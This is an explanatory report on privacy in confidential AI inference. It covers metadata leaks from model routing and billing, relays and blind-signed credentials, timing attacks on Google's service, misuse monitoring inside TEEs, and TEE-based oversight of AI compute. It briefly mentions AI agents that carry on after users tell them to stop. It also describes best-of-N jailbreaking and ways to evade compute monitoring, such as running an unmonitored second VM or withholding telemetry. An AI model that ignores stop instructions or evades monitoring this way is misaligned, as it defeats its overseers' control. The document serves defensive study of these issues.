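The medical results are less reliable because a language model decided which requests were medical. Only 70% of the WildChat requests it labelled medical had the same label in a reference set, below the 85% Chen had required. Another AI model had labelled the reference set, so the 70% is also uncertain. The harassment and self-harm labels in the LMSYS data came from OpenAI's moderation system, and Chen did not check them.

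Token count alone separated harassment from other requests with an AUC of about 0.78, and adding the routing decision raised this by only 0.01. The routing decision raised the AUC by about 0.05 for self-harm and 0.11 for medical requests. An observer may therefore learn more from token counts than from the model's name. The two quality-and-cost routers are fairly old, and Chen has not yet measured a commercial one.

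### Evening out the routing

A router can hide the pattern by sending the same share of each category to the strong model. If it normally sends 40% of requests of a certain length there, it would send 40% of the medical requests of that length and 40% of the rest, choosing the highest-scoring requests in each group. When Chen applied this to RouteLLM using the study's own medical labels, the gap between medical and other requests almost disappeared. Benchmark accuracy changed by at most 0.2 points.

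In practice the router would need a classifier to spot medical requests, and a lightweight one removed only about half of the gap. Even with the study's labels in place of a classifier, the AUC for identifying users who often ask medical questions fell only from 0.72 to 0.60. Treating all sensitive topics as one group also failed, because RouteLLM favored the strong model for sexual requests and the weak one for harassment, and the two effects offset each other.

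Another defence sends one request in each pair to the strong model and the other to the weak model. Every user then has the same balance, and the total reveals nothing after an even number of requests. But the router still chooses freely for the first request in each pair, and the second goes to the other model. Anyone with the ordered log can read the router's real choices from the first requests and ignore the second ones. An attacker who did this reached an AUC of 0.73 after 20 requests, about as high as with no defence.

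### Coarser bills and flat prices

The attack that reached 0.71 used only a count, so replacing an itemised log with a summary of requests per model would barely help. In a related test, the attack reached 0.72 with the count and 0.74 with the full log. A bill showing only total cost revealed somewhat less, at 0.65. A service could go further by charging the same price whichever model answered, so that the bill would not depend on the router.

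Flat subscriptions remove token counts from the bill but not necessarily from the provider's records. Tinfoil charges $20 a month for its chat product, yet it lists token counts among the data it sees for each request, with no exception for chat. Providers also need to limit heavy users. Stripe's *Bill for LLM tokens* describes a common arrangement, a flat fee that covers a usage allowance with extra charges beyond it, which requires the provider to measure usage.

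Prepayment can hide who is paying while leaving the size of each request exposed. In *ZK API Usage Credits*, Crapis and Buterin propose that users deposit money once and then spend it anonymously. Each call reserves a maximum price, and the server refunds the unused part. If the hospital letter reserved 2 cents, the server would refund 1.3 cents, which reveals that the letter cost 0.7 cents.

In a reply to the proposal, omarespejel, a former Hugging Face engineer, suggests fixed price classes instead. The user chooses an input size and a maximum output size from a short list, such as 256, 512, 1,024 or 2,048 tokens, and pays a set price with no refund. The hospital letter would fall into the 2,048-token class for input and the 512-token class for output. At the earlier prices it would cost 0.92 cents instead of 0.7, or 32% more, which is within omarespejel's estimate of 20% to 40%. The user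 must guess the answer's length in advance, and an answer that needed 600 tokens would stop at 512.

### Checking a bill without exposing each request

Bills with less detail are harder to check. Hidden reasoning tokens are an extreme case. *IMMACULATE* (2026), a proposal for auditing AI services, points out that customers pay for these tokens but cannot verify the count. *Token Inflation* (2026) examines three ways of auditing such charges and concludes that they can discourage overcharging but cannot guarantee an accurate bill. It recommends tying the counts to evidence of the actual computation, for example from attested inference.

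Du and colleagues show that a bill can be wrong even when every receipt on it is genuine. Suppose an AI agent makes two calls, and a gateway bills for one twice and omits the other. The sum is correct, but the customer has paid for the wrong work. To catch this, their system gives every call an identifier and requires exactly one receipt for each call that the provider accepted. An auditor then needs an itemised history, which a privacy-minded service would prefer not to keep. In their design, both the gateway and the provider keep the receipts.

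A TEE could partly solve this problem by sending the itemised counts to the customer, encrypted with each answer, and releasing only the monthly total to the operator. The customer would check the bill against the sum of these counts. Tinfoil's customers can already do this because its responses include token counts, although the company also receives the counts. Customers would still have to trust the attested meter's count of hidden reasoning tokens.

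If the two figures disagree, the customer has to show the operator or an outside auditor at least some of the individual counts to prove an overcharge. According to omarespejel, an anonymous customer would have to give up anonymity to dispute a charge under the refund scheme.

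## How private-inference services limit what the operator learns

The operator learns much less from a record of 1,500 input tokens and 400 output tokens if nobody can tell who sent the request. Apple, Google and Meta therefore try to separate each request from its sender before the request reaches the server. Services that sell to businesses generally need to know which customer to bill, so they rely mainly on the TEE.

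### Separating a request from its sender

#### The relay

When the user sends the hospital letter, their phone encrypts it so that only the protected machine can read it, then sends it to a relay run by another company. The relay replaces the phone's internet address with its own and forwards the encrypted letter. The relay also passes the encrypted answer back to the phone.

Apple uses a standard called Oblivious HTTP for this, according to the data-security company IronCore Labs. Apple's relay is Cloudflare, according to the AI Engineer conference's summary of a 2025 talk. *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025), a review that Google commissioned from the security firm NCC Group, names Cloudflare and Fastly as Google's relays.

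The relay's operator can see the user's address, the time of the request, the approximate size of the encrypted request and the pattern in which the response streams back. The operator could therefore try to infer the topic, as the *Whisper Leak* classifiers did, and link it to the user's address. Padding and stream shaping inside the TEE would protect the user from both the relay's operator and the host operator.

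#### Blind-signed credentials

A service still has to reject unauthorised users and limit heavy ones. If the phone logged in with an account name, that name would identify the sender despite the relay. In the talk that AI Engineer summarises, Mortensen compares the solution to an arcade coin, which works in the machine without showing who bought it.

The coin is a number that the service signs without seeing it. The issuer, the server that hands out coins, has a public key (N, e) and a secret number d. Raising a number to the power e and then to the power d, keeping only the remainder after division by N each time, gives back the original number.

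1. The phone picks a random token m and a random blinding number r. It sends the issuer b = m × rᵉ, along with proof that it is a genuine device.
2. The issuer checks the device and how many passes it has already collected, then returns bᵈ = mᵈ × r.
3. The phone divides by r and keeps the signature s = mᵈ.
4. Later, the phone presents m and s through the relay. The service checks that sᵉ = m, which shows that the issuer signed the token.

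Suppose N = 33, e = 3 and d = 7, toy values chosen for illustration, and the phone picks m = 5 and r = 2. The phone computes 5 × 2³ = 40 and sends 7, the remainder after dividing by 33. The issuer computes 7⁷ and returns its remainder, 28, which the phone divides by 2 to get s = 14. The check works because 14³ = 2,744 has a remainder of 5, which equals m.

The issuer saw only the number 7. It would also have seen 7 if the phone had picked m = 13 and r = 4, so when token 5 appears later, the issuer can't connect it to this phone. In real systems N has hundreds of digits, and the phone scrambles the token with a hash function first so that nobody can forge one.

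A dishonest issuer could still mark a user by signing that user's tokens with a key it uses for no one else. The key that verified the token would then identify the user. Phones therefore need a way to check that everyone is using the same public key.

In Google's system, the phone proves it is genuine with a certificate that the manufacturer built in. Anderson and colleagues point out that a malicious app could therefore use up the phone's quota of passes, which would lock the user out but wouldn't expose any data.

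#### Routing that can't single out a user

An attacker who has compromised only one machine out of 10,000 can still target a particular person if they can steer that person's requests to it. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* calls protection against this "non-targetability" and makes it one of the system's core requirements.

In Apple's design, a load balancer, the program that spreads requests across machines, sends the phone a list of a few machines. The phone encrypts its request so that only those machines can read it. The load balancer receives neither the user's IP address nor their account, so it has no basis for directing a particular person's request to a compromised machine.

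If the set contains five machines chosen at random, the chance that the compromised one can read the hospital letter is 5 in 10,000, or 0.05%. The protection weakens with repeated use. Someone who sends 20 requests a day makes 600 in a month, and the chance that the compromised machine can read at least one of them is

1 − (1 − 0.0005)⁶⁰⁰ ≈ 26%.

The attacker would get a random sample of all users' requests and could not choose whose. That leak is serious but of little use for watching a particular person.

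Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024), an early appraisal of Apple's design, notes that non-targetability also reduces the damage from hardware leaks. In the tokenizer attack on Intel TDX, for example, the attacker needed six hours to prepare one machine. That effort would be worthwhile if the targeted person's prompts then arrived there, but non-targetability is meant to prevent the attacker from steering them to that machine.

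Anderson and colleagues explain that in Google's system, a server inside a TEE decides which of Google's AI chips will process a request, so an administrator can't redirect the request without changing protected software.

Routing needs some information about the request, such as which model it is for. If only a few people use a particular model, the operator could send all requests for that model to one machine without knowing who made them.

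#### What each party learns about the hospital letter

In this example, the phone collects a pass at 14:02:05 and the letter arrives two seconds later.

| Party | Without these measures | With all three |
|---|---|---|
| Relay | No relay | User's address, 14:02:07, about 6,000 bytes, rhythm of the answer |
| Issuer of passes | User's account at login | User's device, which collected a pass at 14:02:05 |
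| Gateway | Account, address, model, time and size | Valid pass, relay's address, model, time and size |
| Host operator | User's address, machine, time, size and GPU activity | The same, but with the relay's address |
| Software inside the TEE | The letter | The letter |

The relay hides the sender's address from the host operator, but nothing else about the request. If a user sends a letter about a patient, the software inside the TEE still reads all of it, probably including the patient's name. Anderson and colleagues accept this as unavoidable because the model has to process whatever the user sends. If the TEE fails, a name in the letter can still identify the patient despite the relay.

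### What the services promise

The six designs differ in who runs the machines and in how much outsiders can check.

| Service | Host operator | What the operator should not see | What stays visible or depends on trust | Can outsiders check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple Private Cloud Compute | Apple, or Google for some newer workloads | Requests, answers and who sent them | The gateway reads the pass and routing details. Apple names side channels as a threat on Google's machines | Yes, through published software, research tools and a bug bounty |
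| Meta Private Processing | Meta or its cloud provider | WhatsApp messages and summaries | Users have to trust the relay's operator and the abuse monitoring | Two security firms have reviewed it |
| Google Private AI Compute | Google | Requests, answers and who sent them | Google's design brief does not discuss message sizes or timing | Only auditors with access to Google's internal systems |
| Anthropic's design guide | A cloud company | Prompts and answers, the weights, or both | Operators may be able to shut down, copy or reconfigure machines | The guide makes customer audits optional |
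| OpenAI private inference (in testing) | Not named in reports on the test | Prompts and answers | A companion system shows OpenAI the category and severity of safety alerts | OpenAI promises independent verification |
| Tinfoil | Tinfoil | Prompts and answers | Timing, power and input/output patterns, plus token counts for each account | Yes, clients can check attestation |

#### Apple

Apple rules out any back door for its own engineers, even during a serious outage. On Google Cloud, it also does more than other services to protect against the host operator. It says it doesn't rely solely on confidential computing to stop attacks from outside the virtual machine, including side-channel attacks. It treats the host's software as part of the trusted system, subject to the same public inspection as the rest.

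Tinfoil's Drean described the same step as a future possibility. Even with this step, Google still owns the building and could measure a server's power use or record packets at a network switch, which the attested host software does not control.

Apple also has some protections against physical tampering. It keeps a permanent ledger of every Google Cloud machine in the service, which would make it harder to add an unknown one. For parts that could leak data if compromised, attestation depends on at least two independent vendors, so one stolen signing key would not be enough. Apple introduced these protections gradually during a summer preview.

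#### Google

Anderson and colleagues explain that Google's phones check whether the server can use a particular key. Google's internal systems let a server use the key only after verifying its hardware's attestation report, which the phones don't check themselves. A rogue administrator therefore can't read requests, but Google as a whole could, by authorising a modified server that copied them elsewhere.

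In that case, only the relay would still protect the user, by making it hard to find one person's requests among everyone else's. Anderson and colleagues consider Google's power over the system unavoidable, because Google also designs the chips that run the model. They know of no commercially reasonable protection that Google left out.

Google's design brief, *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025), says that Google can see only anonymous usage statistics, and only where a product needs them. TEEs combine users' data before Google sees the totals.

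#### Meta

*Private AI clouds are the future of inference* compares Apple's, Google's and Meta's services. It says all three offer real privacy benefits, but not the same guarantees as end-to-end encryption between two people. Users still have to trust the chip maker, the companies that run the relays and the systems that monitor abuse.

This matters particularly for Meta because ordinary WhatsApp messages are end-to-end encrypted. When a user asks for a summary, that encryption no longer protects the messages being summarized, and their privacy depends on a TEE and a relay.

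#### Anthropic and OpenAI

The guide by Pattern Labs and Anthropic is a reference design, not a product. It doesn't include a relay among the parties it describes, so the basic arrangement hides the text from the provider but not the customer's identity.

In their guide, Pattern Labs and Anthropic distinguish two kinds of operator access. The data plane is the route into the running machines, and the control plane is the set of administrative tools that can stop, copy or reconfigure them. A provider may block its own data-plane access but keep control-plane access. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest restricting both but concede that such restrictions can be difficult for outsiders to verify.

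The guide also lists protection against side-channel attacks among the features of hardware isolation. That is more than Intel and AMD promise.

Anthropic has also given business customers more control over stored data. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI测试“私密推理* (2026), a report by a Chinese technology news service, says that a system Anthropic announced in September keeps the data in the customer's own cloud account, encrypted with the customer's keys. The announcement followed a complaint about storage. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that Anthropic had required business users of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to accept 30 days of data retention. Unlike a TEE, which protects the prompt during computation, moving the stored copy protects it after the model has answered.

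OpenAI began testing private inference with a small group of customers on November 25, 2026. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference*, reports that prompts and answers stay protected inside attested hardware, so in theory OpenAI's own engineers can't read them. OpenAI was still adding capacity and had given no date for a general release. It had not published a price either, according to 凤凰网科技.

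OpenAI selects the companies that take part in such a test as customers, so it knows who they are. If a company sends all its traffic through one account, OpenAI may still be unable to tell which employee sent a request.

OpenAI also plans to learn a little about some requests. Its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes Private Safety Processing, which automatically scans a customer's related interactions. OpenAI's staff see only an alert's category and severity, unless the customer chooses to share more. Under an exception that predates this system, OpenAI keeps images it flags as possible child sexual abuse material for manual review, even for customers with zero data retention.

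#### Tinfoil and other independent providers

Tinfoil is more open than most services about what the host can still see. The company says in its documentation that the host can observe input and output behaviour, which may reveal sensitive metadata, but adds that "in most cases this is not an issue". That is too reassuring for a chat service that streams its answers, because packet sizes and timings can reveal information about the conversation.

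Tinfoil's billing ties each request to an account, but some other providers try to hide the sender. OpenGradient's *Private LLM Inference* describes a service that combines Oblivious HTTP with TEEs. But OpenGradient takes payment on a public blockchain, so a user who pays from an identifiable wallet could leave a record that the Oblivious HTTP relay doesn't hide.

OpenPCC, an open standard introduced on a Cloud Security Alliance page, specifies an anonymisation scheme to guard against leaks through timing, payments and other metadata.

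### Testing the separation

The NCC Group review is the most detailed public test of whether a relay keeps senders anonymous. Ten consultants spent 100 working days on Google's system, mostly between April and September 2025. They did not examine the AMD-based computing platform or the phone apps.

Anderson and colleagues report eleven findings and rate three of them as medium risk and none higher. Two would let an attacker overload the service. The third is that the timing of requests can reveal who sent them.

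#### Matching arrival times

Google runs both the issuer and the host, so it can compare their records without anyone else's help. For example, the issuer may record that a phone collected a pass at 14:02:05, and the host may record a request from an unknown sender at 14:02:07. If nobody else used the service in those two seconds, Google can infer that the phone sent the request.

Google's procedure makes this easier than necessary. Anderson and colleagues describe a four-step handshake in which the phone obtains one pass for the relay and then repeats the exchange with a random number from the server it has just reached. Each step sets an earliest and a latest possible time for the others, which rules out more candidates.

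If phones could collect passes hours in advance, the times when the issuer handed them out would reveal almost nothing about when a request was sent. Google calls its tokens "cacheable", which suggests that it intended phones to do this. But a phone can't collect the second pass early, because getting it requires the random number from the current session.

Anderson and colleagues rated the timing attack's exploitability as low because the service is busy and an attacker would need a privileged position in the network. They still call timing the most prominent privacy risk in the system, because a single insider could in principle carry out the attack and would be unlikely to get caught.

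Google replied that the risk is theoretical and that traffic from many users adds enough noise to prevent matching. Anderson and colleagues understood that Google was also developing a fix.

The reply is reasonable for a busy service, but it doesn't support the stronger claim in Google's brief that singling out one user's data is "computationally infeasible". In cryptography, that phrase means an attack would need more computing power than anyone has, whereas comparing two lists of times needs very little. The user's protection depends on how many other users there are.

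#### How much cover a crowd gives

The size of the crowd can be estimated with a simple model. Suppose each user sends 20 requests spread evenly over a 50,000-second day, which is about 14 hours. The chance that a particular person collected a pass in a given two-second window is

q = 20 × 2 / 50,000 = 0.0008.

Among U users, the expected number who fit a request but didn't send it is U × q, where q is the chance that any one of them fits. If the operator knows that k requests came from the same sender, it can rule out anyone who doesn't fit all of them, and the expected number falls to U × qᵏ.

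| Users of the service | Others who fit one request | Others who fit two | Others who fit three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.08 | Almost none | Almost none |
| 10,000 | 8 | 0.006 | Almost none |
| 1 million | 800 | 0.64 | 0.0005 |
| 100 million | 80,000 | 64 | 0.05 |

A service with 100 users gives them almost no anonymity, because the chance that no other user fits a given request is about 92%. Independent providers with few customers could therefore adopt the same relay and cryptography as Apple and still offer much less anonymity.

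Even with a million users, a service hides who sent a request well only if the operator can't tell which requests came from the same person. Otherwise, the operator can narrow down the sender by checking who was active at the time of each request. Real users would be somewhat harder to identify than the model suggests, because people tend to be active at the same times of day, so the same other users would remain possible senders.

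Google designed its system to prevent this linking. According to Anderson and colleagues, the phone starts a new session for each prompt, so nothing in the protocol shows that two prompts came from the same person.

#### Rare sizes and habits

The size of a request can restore the link between it and the phone that sent it. Anderson and colleagues give the example of someone who regularly uploads large documents. Each time an unusually large request arrives, Google could list the phones that had just collected passes, and the same phone would appear on every list. Someone who always sends two requests at once could stand out in the same way.

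They think this would work only against people whose requests are both unusual and predictable. But requests in an ordinary conversation can also be linked, because the size of the follow-up question about the hospital letter fits the exchange before it. With a million users, the two matching requests would leave fewer than one other candidate on average.

Anderson and colleagues found that Google's system adds no padding, and they recommend adding it for sensitive uses. They also point out that some requests follow events outside the service, for example when a phone summarises a call as soon as it ends. An observer who knew when the call ended could look for a request at that moment.

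#### When the relay and the host cooperate

The relay's records and the host's records both include sizes as well as times, so comparing them is much easier. With a million users in the model above, 400 requests arrive per second. About 20 others would arrive within 0.05 seconds of the hospital letter. If lengths are spread evenly over 10,000 values, the expected number with exactly the same length is

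20 / 10,000 = 0.002.

The two companies could therefore match almost every request to an address. Padding to ten equally common sizes would leave about two other candidates, but the companies could probably rule those out from the duration and rhythm of the answer.

Google's arrangement protects users if only one company misbehaves. Anderson and colleagues conclude that users stay anonymous even if all of Google tried to identify them, as long as the relay operator refused to help. This conclusion covers only the protection the relay provides, not the timing attack, which Google could attempt alone. Users are also safe if an attacker takes over only Cloudflare or Fastly.

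Anderson and colleagues list several obstacles to cooperation, including the relay companies' contracts and the damage to both companies' reputations if anyone found out. They think cooperation would most likely come from a court order to both companies, but that Google's plan to let outsiders verify its running software would probably make even court-ordered cooperation detectable.

That would help against an order to read requests, because Google would have to change the software inside the TEE to comply. It would help less against an order for metadata, because both companies could hand over any ordinary traffic records they kept without changing that software.

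Apple's use of Google Cloud splits the roles further. If Apple issues the passes, Cloudflare runs the relay and Google runs the host, then Google can't compare when passes were issued with when requests arrived unless it has Apple's records. Google therefore learns less about the sender from hosting these workloads than it could from running its own service.

### Who can check the promises

Apple gives outsiders the most material for checking its privacy claims. It says it will publish all the software that runs on Google Cloud and give researchers access to live machines in a special research mode. *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* offers rewards for finding flaws in Apple's privacy claims and explains in a technical guide how requests reach a machine without revealing the sender.

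Dittmar and colleagues also examined the service without using Apple's official route. They reverse-engineered the software on Apple's devices, opened interfaces that Apple had not made public and sent their own queries to the model. This gives independent evidence about what a device sends, but it can't show what Apple or its relay records afterwards.

Formal audits may cover only part of a service. Apple (2025) published an assurance report for the year to July 2025, but it covers the system that sets up the machines. A clean result in that audit provides little evidence about whether someone could match a relay's records with a host's.

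Google's service was much harder to check in 2025. Google published fingerprints of its programs in a public ledger, but Anderson and colleagues found that auditors couldn't verify what was running without access to Google's internal systems. The instructions also didn't explain how to confirm that the signing keys were genuine, so a program signed with an attacker's key could have passed. One verification tool repeated whatever text it received, and the reviewers used this flaw to make it display a fake program as valid. Google says it has fixed the tool.

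Google plans to let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence and to extend its bug bounty to the service. Until then, users depend on reviewers Google has chosen.

Meta's service has had two outside reviews, one by Trail of Bits and one by NCC Group, which published its report in 2025. OpenAI's test is too recent to have a comparable record of outside review. Faisal expects independent verification to be the real test of OpenAI's claims.

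Independent providers often publish their code, which lets anyone look for flaws, but volunteers do most of the checking. Miller knows of no bug bounty that covers any of these companies' private-inference services.

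## What metadata can tell an operator about misuse

A service that prevents its staff from reading prompts hides requests for help with extortion as well as hospital letters. An ordinary provider can scan prompts, keep the suspicious ones and have staff review them. When only the TEE can read the text, the provider has to give this up or run the scanning inside the TEE.

Checking each prompt separately also misses some abuse. Anthropic used this argument to defend keeping business customers' data for 30 days, according to 新智元's *OpenAI官宣：你的数据一字不留！Anthropic隔天松口：你可以自己保管* (2026). In best-of-N jailbreaking, an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request, hoping one gets past the model's safeguards. Any single version may look like an ordinary question. OpenAI mentions people who coordinate across several accounts, and AI agents that carry on after the user has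 told them to stop.

### What the operator can still act on

The host operator can count and time requests, and measure their size and power use. Whoever runs the gateway and billing also knows the account, payment method, model and usually the token counts. These records are most useful against abuse that takes many requests.

Suppose an attacker sends 500 versions of a 1,000-byte prompt from one account in ten minutes. The operator sees 500 requests of nearly the same size and, if the model keeps refusing, mostly short answers. It could slow the account down or ask the customer for an explanation without reading the prompts or answers. Padding would hide the sizes but not the number of requests.

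| Kind of misuse | What the records might show | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N jailbreaking | Hundreds of similar requests within minutes | A company testing a prompt template |
| Copying a model by training another on its answers | A huge number of answers, perhaps across accounts with the same payment details | A large job, such as labelling documents |
| Stolen account | A sudden change in volume, hours or choice of model | A new app or a new employee |
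| Secretly training a model on rented machines | High power use for days or weeks | A busy inference service |
| One harmful question | Nothing unusual | Almost any other question |

Model copying is a concern for providers. OpenAI's *Security* news page lists a September 2026 report on how the company disrupted a coordinated campaign to copy models.

The last row of the table is the hard case because a 60-byte question about poisoning someone looks the same to the operator as a 60-byte question about a poisoned pet. Token counts and a router's choice of model differ somewhat between sensitive and ordinary requests, but not enough to justify accusing a user.

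Anonymous credentials make even bulk abuse harder to spot, because the operator can't tell that 500 requests came from one person. The issuer can still limit how many credentials each device collects.

### Classifying harmful prompts from GPU activity

Lv, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *RouteScan*, tried to detect single harmful prompts without reading them. Their method works on mixture-of-experts models and measures how much work each expert does. The GPU starts more threads (parallel strands of work) for an expert that receives more tokens, and in a check of 4,923 such jobs, the number of threads rose linearly with the number of tokens.

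The detector uses only the thread counts from prefill. It first converts them into shares, so that a long prompt doesn't look different merely because it is long. If a layer had four experts and sent each of the hospital letter's 1,500 tokens to one of them, the counts might be 600, 450, 300 and 150, which gives shares of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. It also measures how evenly the work is spread, using

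effective number of experts = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ),

where pᵢ is the share of expert i. Here the result is about 3.6. If all four experts did equal work, it would be 4.

Lv and colleagues then gave more weight to the measurements that consistently separated harmful from harmless prompts across several datasets. They used a linear classifier to turn the weighted measurements into a risk score.

The classifier was tested with four open models on two kinds of GPU, each time on a collection of harmful prompts that it had not trained on. Each harmful prompt was paired with a harmless version that kept the phrasing but replaced the dangerous words. The AUC ranged from 0.919 to 0.999, where 0.5 is chance. At a fixed threshold, the classifier's accuracy was 85% to 98%. For jailbreak techniques it had not seen, the AUC was at least 0.95.

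The twins show that the classifier did not merely recognise a writing style. But the two versions differ mainly in their dangerous words, so the classifier may have learned to detect dangerous subjects rather than harmful intentions. If so, a nurse who asks about a fatal dose could get the same score as a poisoner.

#### Whether it would work in confidential mode

Lv and colleagues collected the thread counts with NVIDIA's profiling software and don't report testing the method in confidential mode. A host operator probably couldn't repeat it there, because confidential mode disables this kind of profiling. Pattern Labs and Anthropic treat such restrictions as part of the protection, since an attacker could use measurement features to get around the isolation.

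Software inside the TEE could count the tokens sent to each expert without a profiler. But it can already read the prompt, so it could run an ordinary text classifier instead. The counts are useful only if someone outside the TEE has to judge the request. Lv and colleagues consider such a case, in which a cooperative provider passes the counts to a regulator who isn't allowed to see prompts.

The regulator would then hold a new record of each request. To find out how much this record reveals, Lv and colleagues trained a model to reconstruct invented medical prompts from the counts. The model recovered no names, dates or diagnoses exactly. A separate classifier for cancer-related prompts reached an AUC of 0.75 on kinds of conversation it had not been trained on. Its predictions with at least 90% confidence were right only 52% of the time.

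These results show that particular attacks failed, but they don't establish that the counts are harmless. The detector works by distinguishing prompts that differ in a few words, so the counts must carry some information about those words.

### Why most alarms would be false

About half of the test prompts were harmful, whereas harmful requests are presumably rare in real traffic. Suppose a detector catches 90% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. On a test split evenly between the two, about 95% of its alarms would be right. If only 1 request in 10,000 were harmful, then in a million requests the detector would catch 90 of the 100 harmful ones and wrongly flag about 50,000 harmless ones, so fewer than 0.2% of its alarms would be right.

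| | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 100 | 999,900 |
| Alarms | 90 | 49,995 |

The share of alarms that are right is

90 / (90 + 49,995) ≈ 0.18%,

or about 555 false alarms for each true one. For half the alarms to be right, the detector could flag only about 1 in 11,000 harmless requests. An ordinary provider could at least have staff read the flagged prompts and dismiss the mistakes. In a confidential service, nobody outside the TEE can do that.

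Combining several requests from the same customer would help a great deal if false alarms occurred at random. Suppose the operator acts only when at least 10 of a customer's 20 requests trigger an alarm. An innocent customer would then have about a 1 in 88 million chance of reaching 10, while someone who sent 20 harmful requests would almost always reach it. In practice, some innocent customers trigger false alarms repeatedly because of the work they do. A toxicologist, for example, may set off the detector every working day.

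### A classifier inside the TEE

A classifier that reads the text should make fewer mistakes than one that uses only GPU activity. It can run inside the TEE, next to the model, and release only a flag. For the hospital letter, it would read the prompt and the answer and find nothing wrong, and the provider would learn only that the exchange wasn't flagged.

OpenAI's Private Safety Processing scans a customer's related requests together and releases a similarly limited result, although OpenAI's August announcement doesn't mention TEEs. The text stays in storage the customer controls, or in OpenAI's storage under the customer's encryption keys. The customer gets the full alert and can investigate it or appeal. Convective's *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You* gives September 22, 2026 as the start of the rollout.

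CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) quotes the analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia, who points out that no system can detect behaviour over time unless it stores some information. "Zero retention" therefore means that the provider keeps nothing it can read, although some data is still kept. Gogia thinks the design is feasible but hard to verify. The design also leaves the evidence with the customer. That works well when a company wants to catch a rogue employee, but if the company itself is the abuser, OpenAI has to decide based on a category and a severity.

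*On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) suggests another way to handle doubtful cases. The first classifier sends flagged text to a second private system, which makes the moderation decision under its own published privacy rules. No person has to read the text, though someone who is wrongly blocked may want a human to review it.

#### Checking the classifier's rules

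Attestation can show users which classifier is run on their prompts. The provider publishes the code, the classifier's weights, the thresholds and the list of possible flags. Outsiders inspect them, build the program themselves and calculate the fingerprint that users' devices should check for in the attestation report.

The fingerprint has to cover everything that affects the result. If the threshold sits in a settings file outside the measured software, the operator can lower it until the classifier flags every prompt, and the report will look the same. Gloria Z warns that omissions like this may be the most likely way these systems fail. Closed software is even harder to check. *OpenPcc* (2026) makes this complaint about Google's service, saying it found no program available to inspect.

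Providers also have a reason to keep a classifier secret, because an attacker with a copy could test prompts against it in private until one got through. A provider could publish only the code that limits what leaves the TEE. With ten categories, three levels of severity and a "no problem" result, there are 31 possible outputs, so each request releases at most

log₂ 31 ≈ 5 bits.

Users could then check how much the classifier reveals, but not what triggers it. A secret classifier could flag criticism of a government as "severe" without exceeding the limit on how much it may reveal.

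#### The flag as metadata

The operator can learn something about the text from a flag. If a patient asks about the hospital letter and mentions suicidal thoughts, the operator learns far more from a flag such as "self-harm, high severity, 14:02:07" than from the length of the prompt. A flag with an account name attached is a sensitive record about a person, and it may be wrong.

Releasing only a daily count of alarms for the whole service would reveal much less about each user, provided the service is busy. But the provider would then know that abuse was happening without knowing whose account to close. A compromise is to name an account only after its number of alarms passes a published threshold.

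A flag can also leak even when the software doesn't release it. In Gloria Z's two-stage design, the host operator could notice that some requests cause extra traffic to the second system. The service could hide this by sending the second system a same-sized message for every request, most of them dummies, and making it do the same work on each.

### Whether to monitor at all

Supporters of monitoring argue that a provider shouldn't sell powerful models without any way to notice serious misuse. Gloria Z adds the political argument that people worried about AI safety may call for a ban on private AI if they think privacy and misuse prevention are incompatible. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, the head of OpenAI's private infrastructure team, argues that encryption and attestation can give guarantees that are stronger than a written policy and that outsiders can audit. Tetali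 says the difficulties include appeals, incidents and software updates.

A central objection to monitoring is that once a scanner reads every prompt, the provider can update it to cover more categories, perhaps because a government demands it. Attestation would show users that the software had changed, but they could only accept the new version or leave. Doctors, defence lawyers and others with legitimate reasons to discuss dangerous subjects would face the most false alarms, while a determined criminal could avoid the scanner by running an open model on their own computer. Gloria Z favours monitoring, but still counts the loss of privacy in the name of AI governance among the worst possible outcomes.

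Another view is that providers should check who their customers are instead of inspecting their prompts. A bank or hospital that has signed a contract has a reputation to protect and can monitor its own employees. The provider could refuse its most capable models to anyone it hasn't vetted, and close accounts when victims or the police report a crime.

Identity checks may well be enough for a service with a few hundred vetted business customers, but they are less convincing for a service open to the public. A thief can use a stolen account that has already passed the check, a verified customer can still do harm, and a reseller may hide thousands of users behind one account. Knowing a customer's name also doesn't help the provider work out which requests to worry about. Identity checks don't have to end anonymity, though. Gloria Z describes a cryptographic proof of age, in which an outside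 company checks the user's identity and the AI service learns only that the user is old enough.

### Using TEEs to oversee AI companies

Gloria Z is mainly interested in laws and treaties that limit what AI companies may do with their computers. A company would declare the work its machines do, and inspectors would check that the declarations were accurate and complete and that the work followed the rules. Attested software could help them check accuracy and rule-following by keeping a tamper-evident log of the computation each request used. Inspectors could check the software without seeing any prompts.

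Completeness is much harder to establish, because attestation covers one virtual machine, not everything its owner runs. The hypervisor could start a second confidential virtual machine with no monitoring in it. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 GPUs, each doing 10¹⁵ operations per second, and its owner secretly uses 1% of them. Reaching 10²⁴ operations, the strict limit in a treaty drafted at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would take

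10²⁴ / (100 × 10¹⁵) = 10⁷ seconds,

or about 116 days.

Inspectors need the host to show how many chips it has, how much computation they do, how much power they draw and how much data crosses the network. Gloria Z also suggests surprise tests. An inspector could demand a quick calculation that a GPU can finish in time only if it has the declared model in its memory, or rerun a random sample of declared work inside another TEE.

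*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) describes a classifier for detecting undeclared training from nine GPU readings taken once a second, including utilisation, power, temperature and traffic to and from the CPU. Average power and utilisation identify work that resembles training, and repeating patterns over time help to settle doubtful cases. In confidential mode, most of these readings come from the driver inside the virtual machine, where a dishonest company could withhold them, leaving inspectors more dependent on external meters. The researchers tested this kind of check on a small scale by comparing reported power with a smart plug's readings for 49 jobs on a desktop computer.

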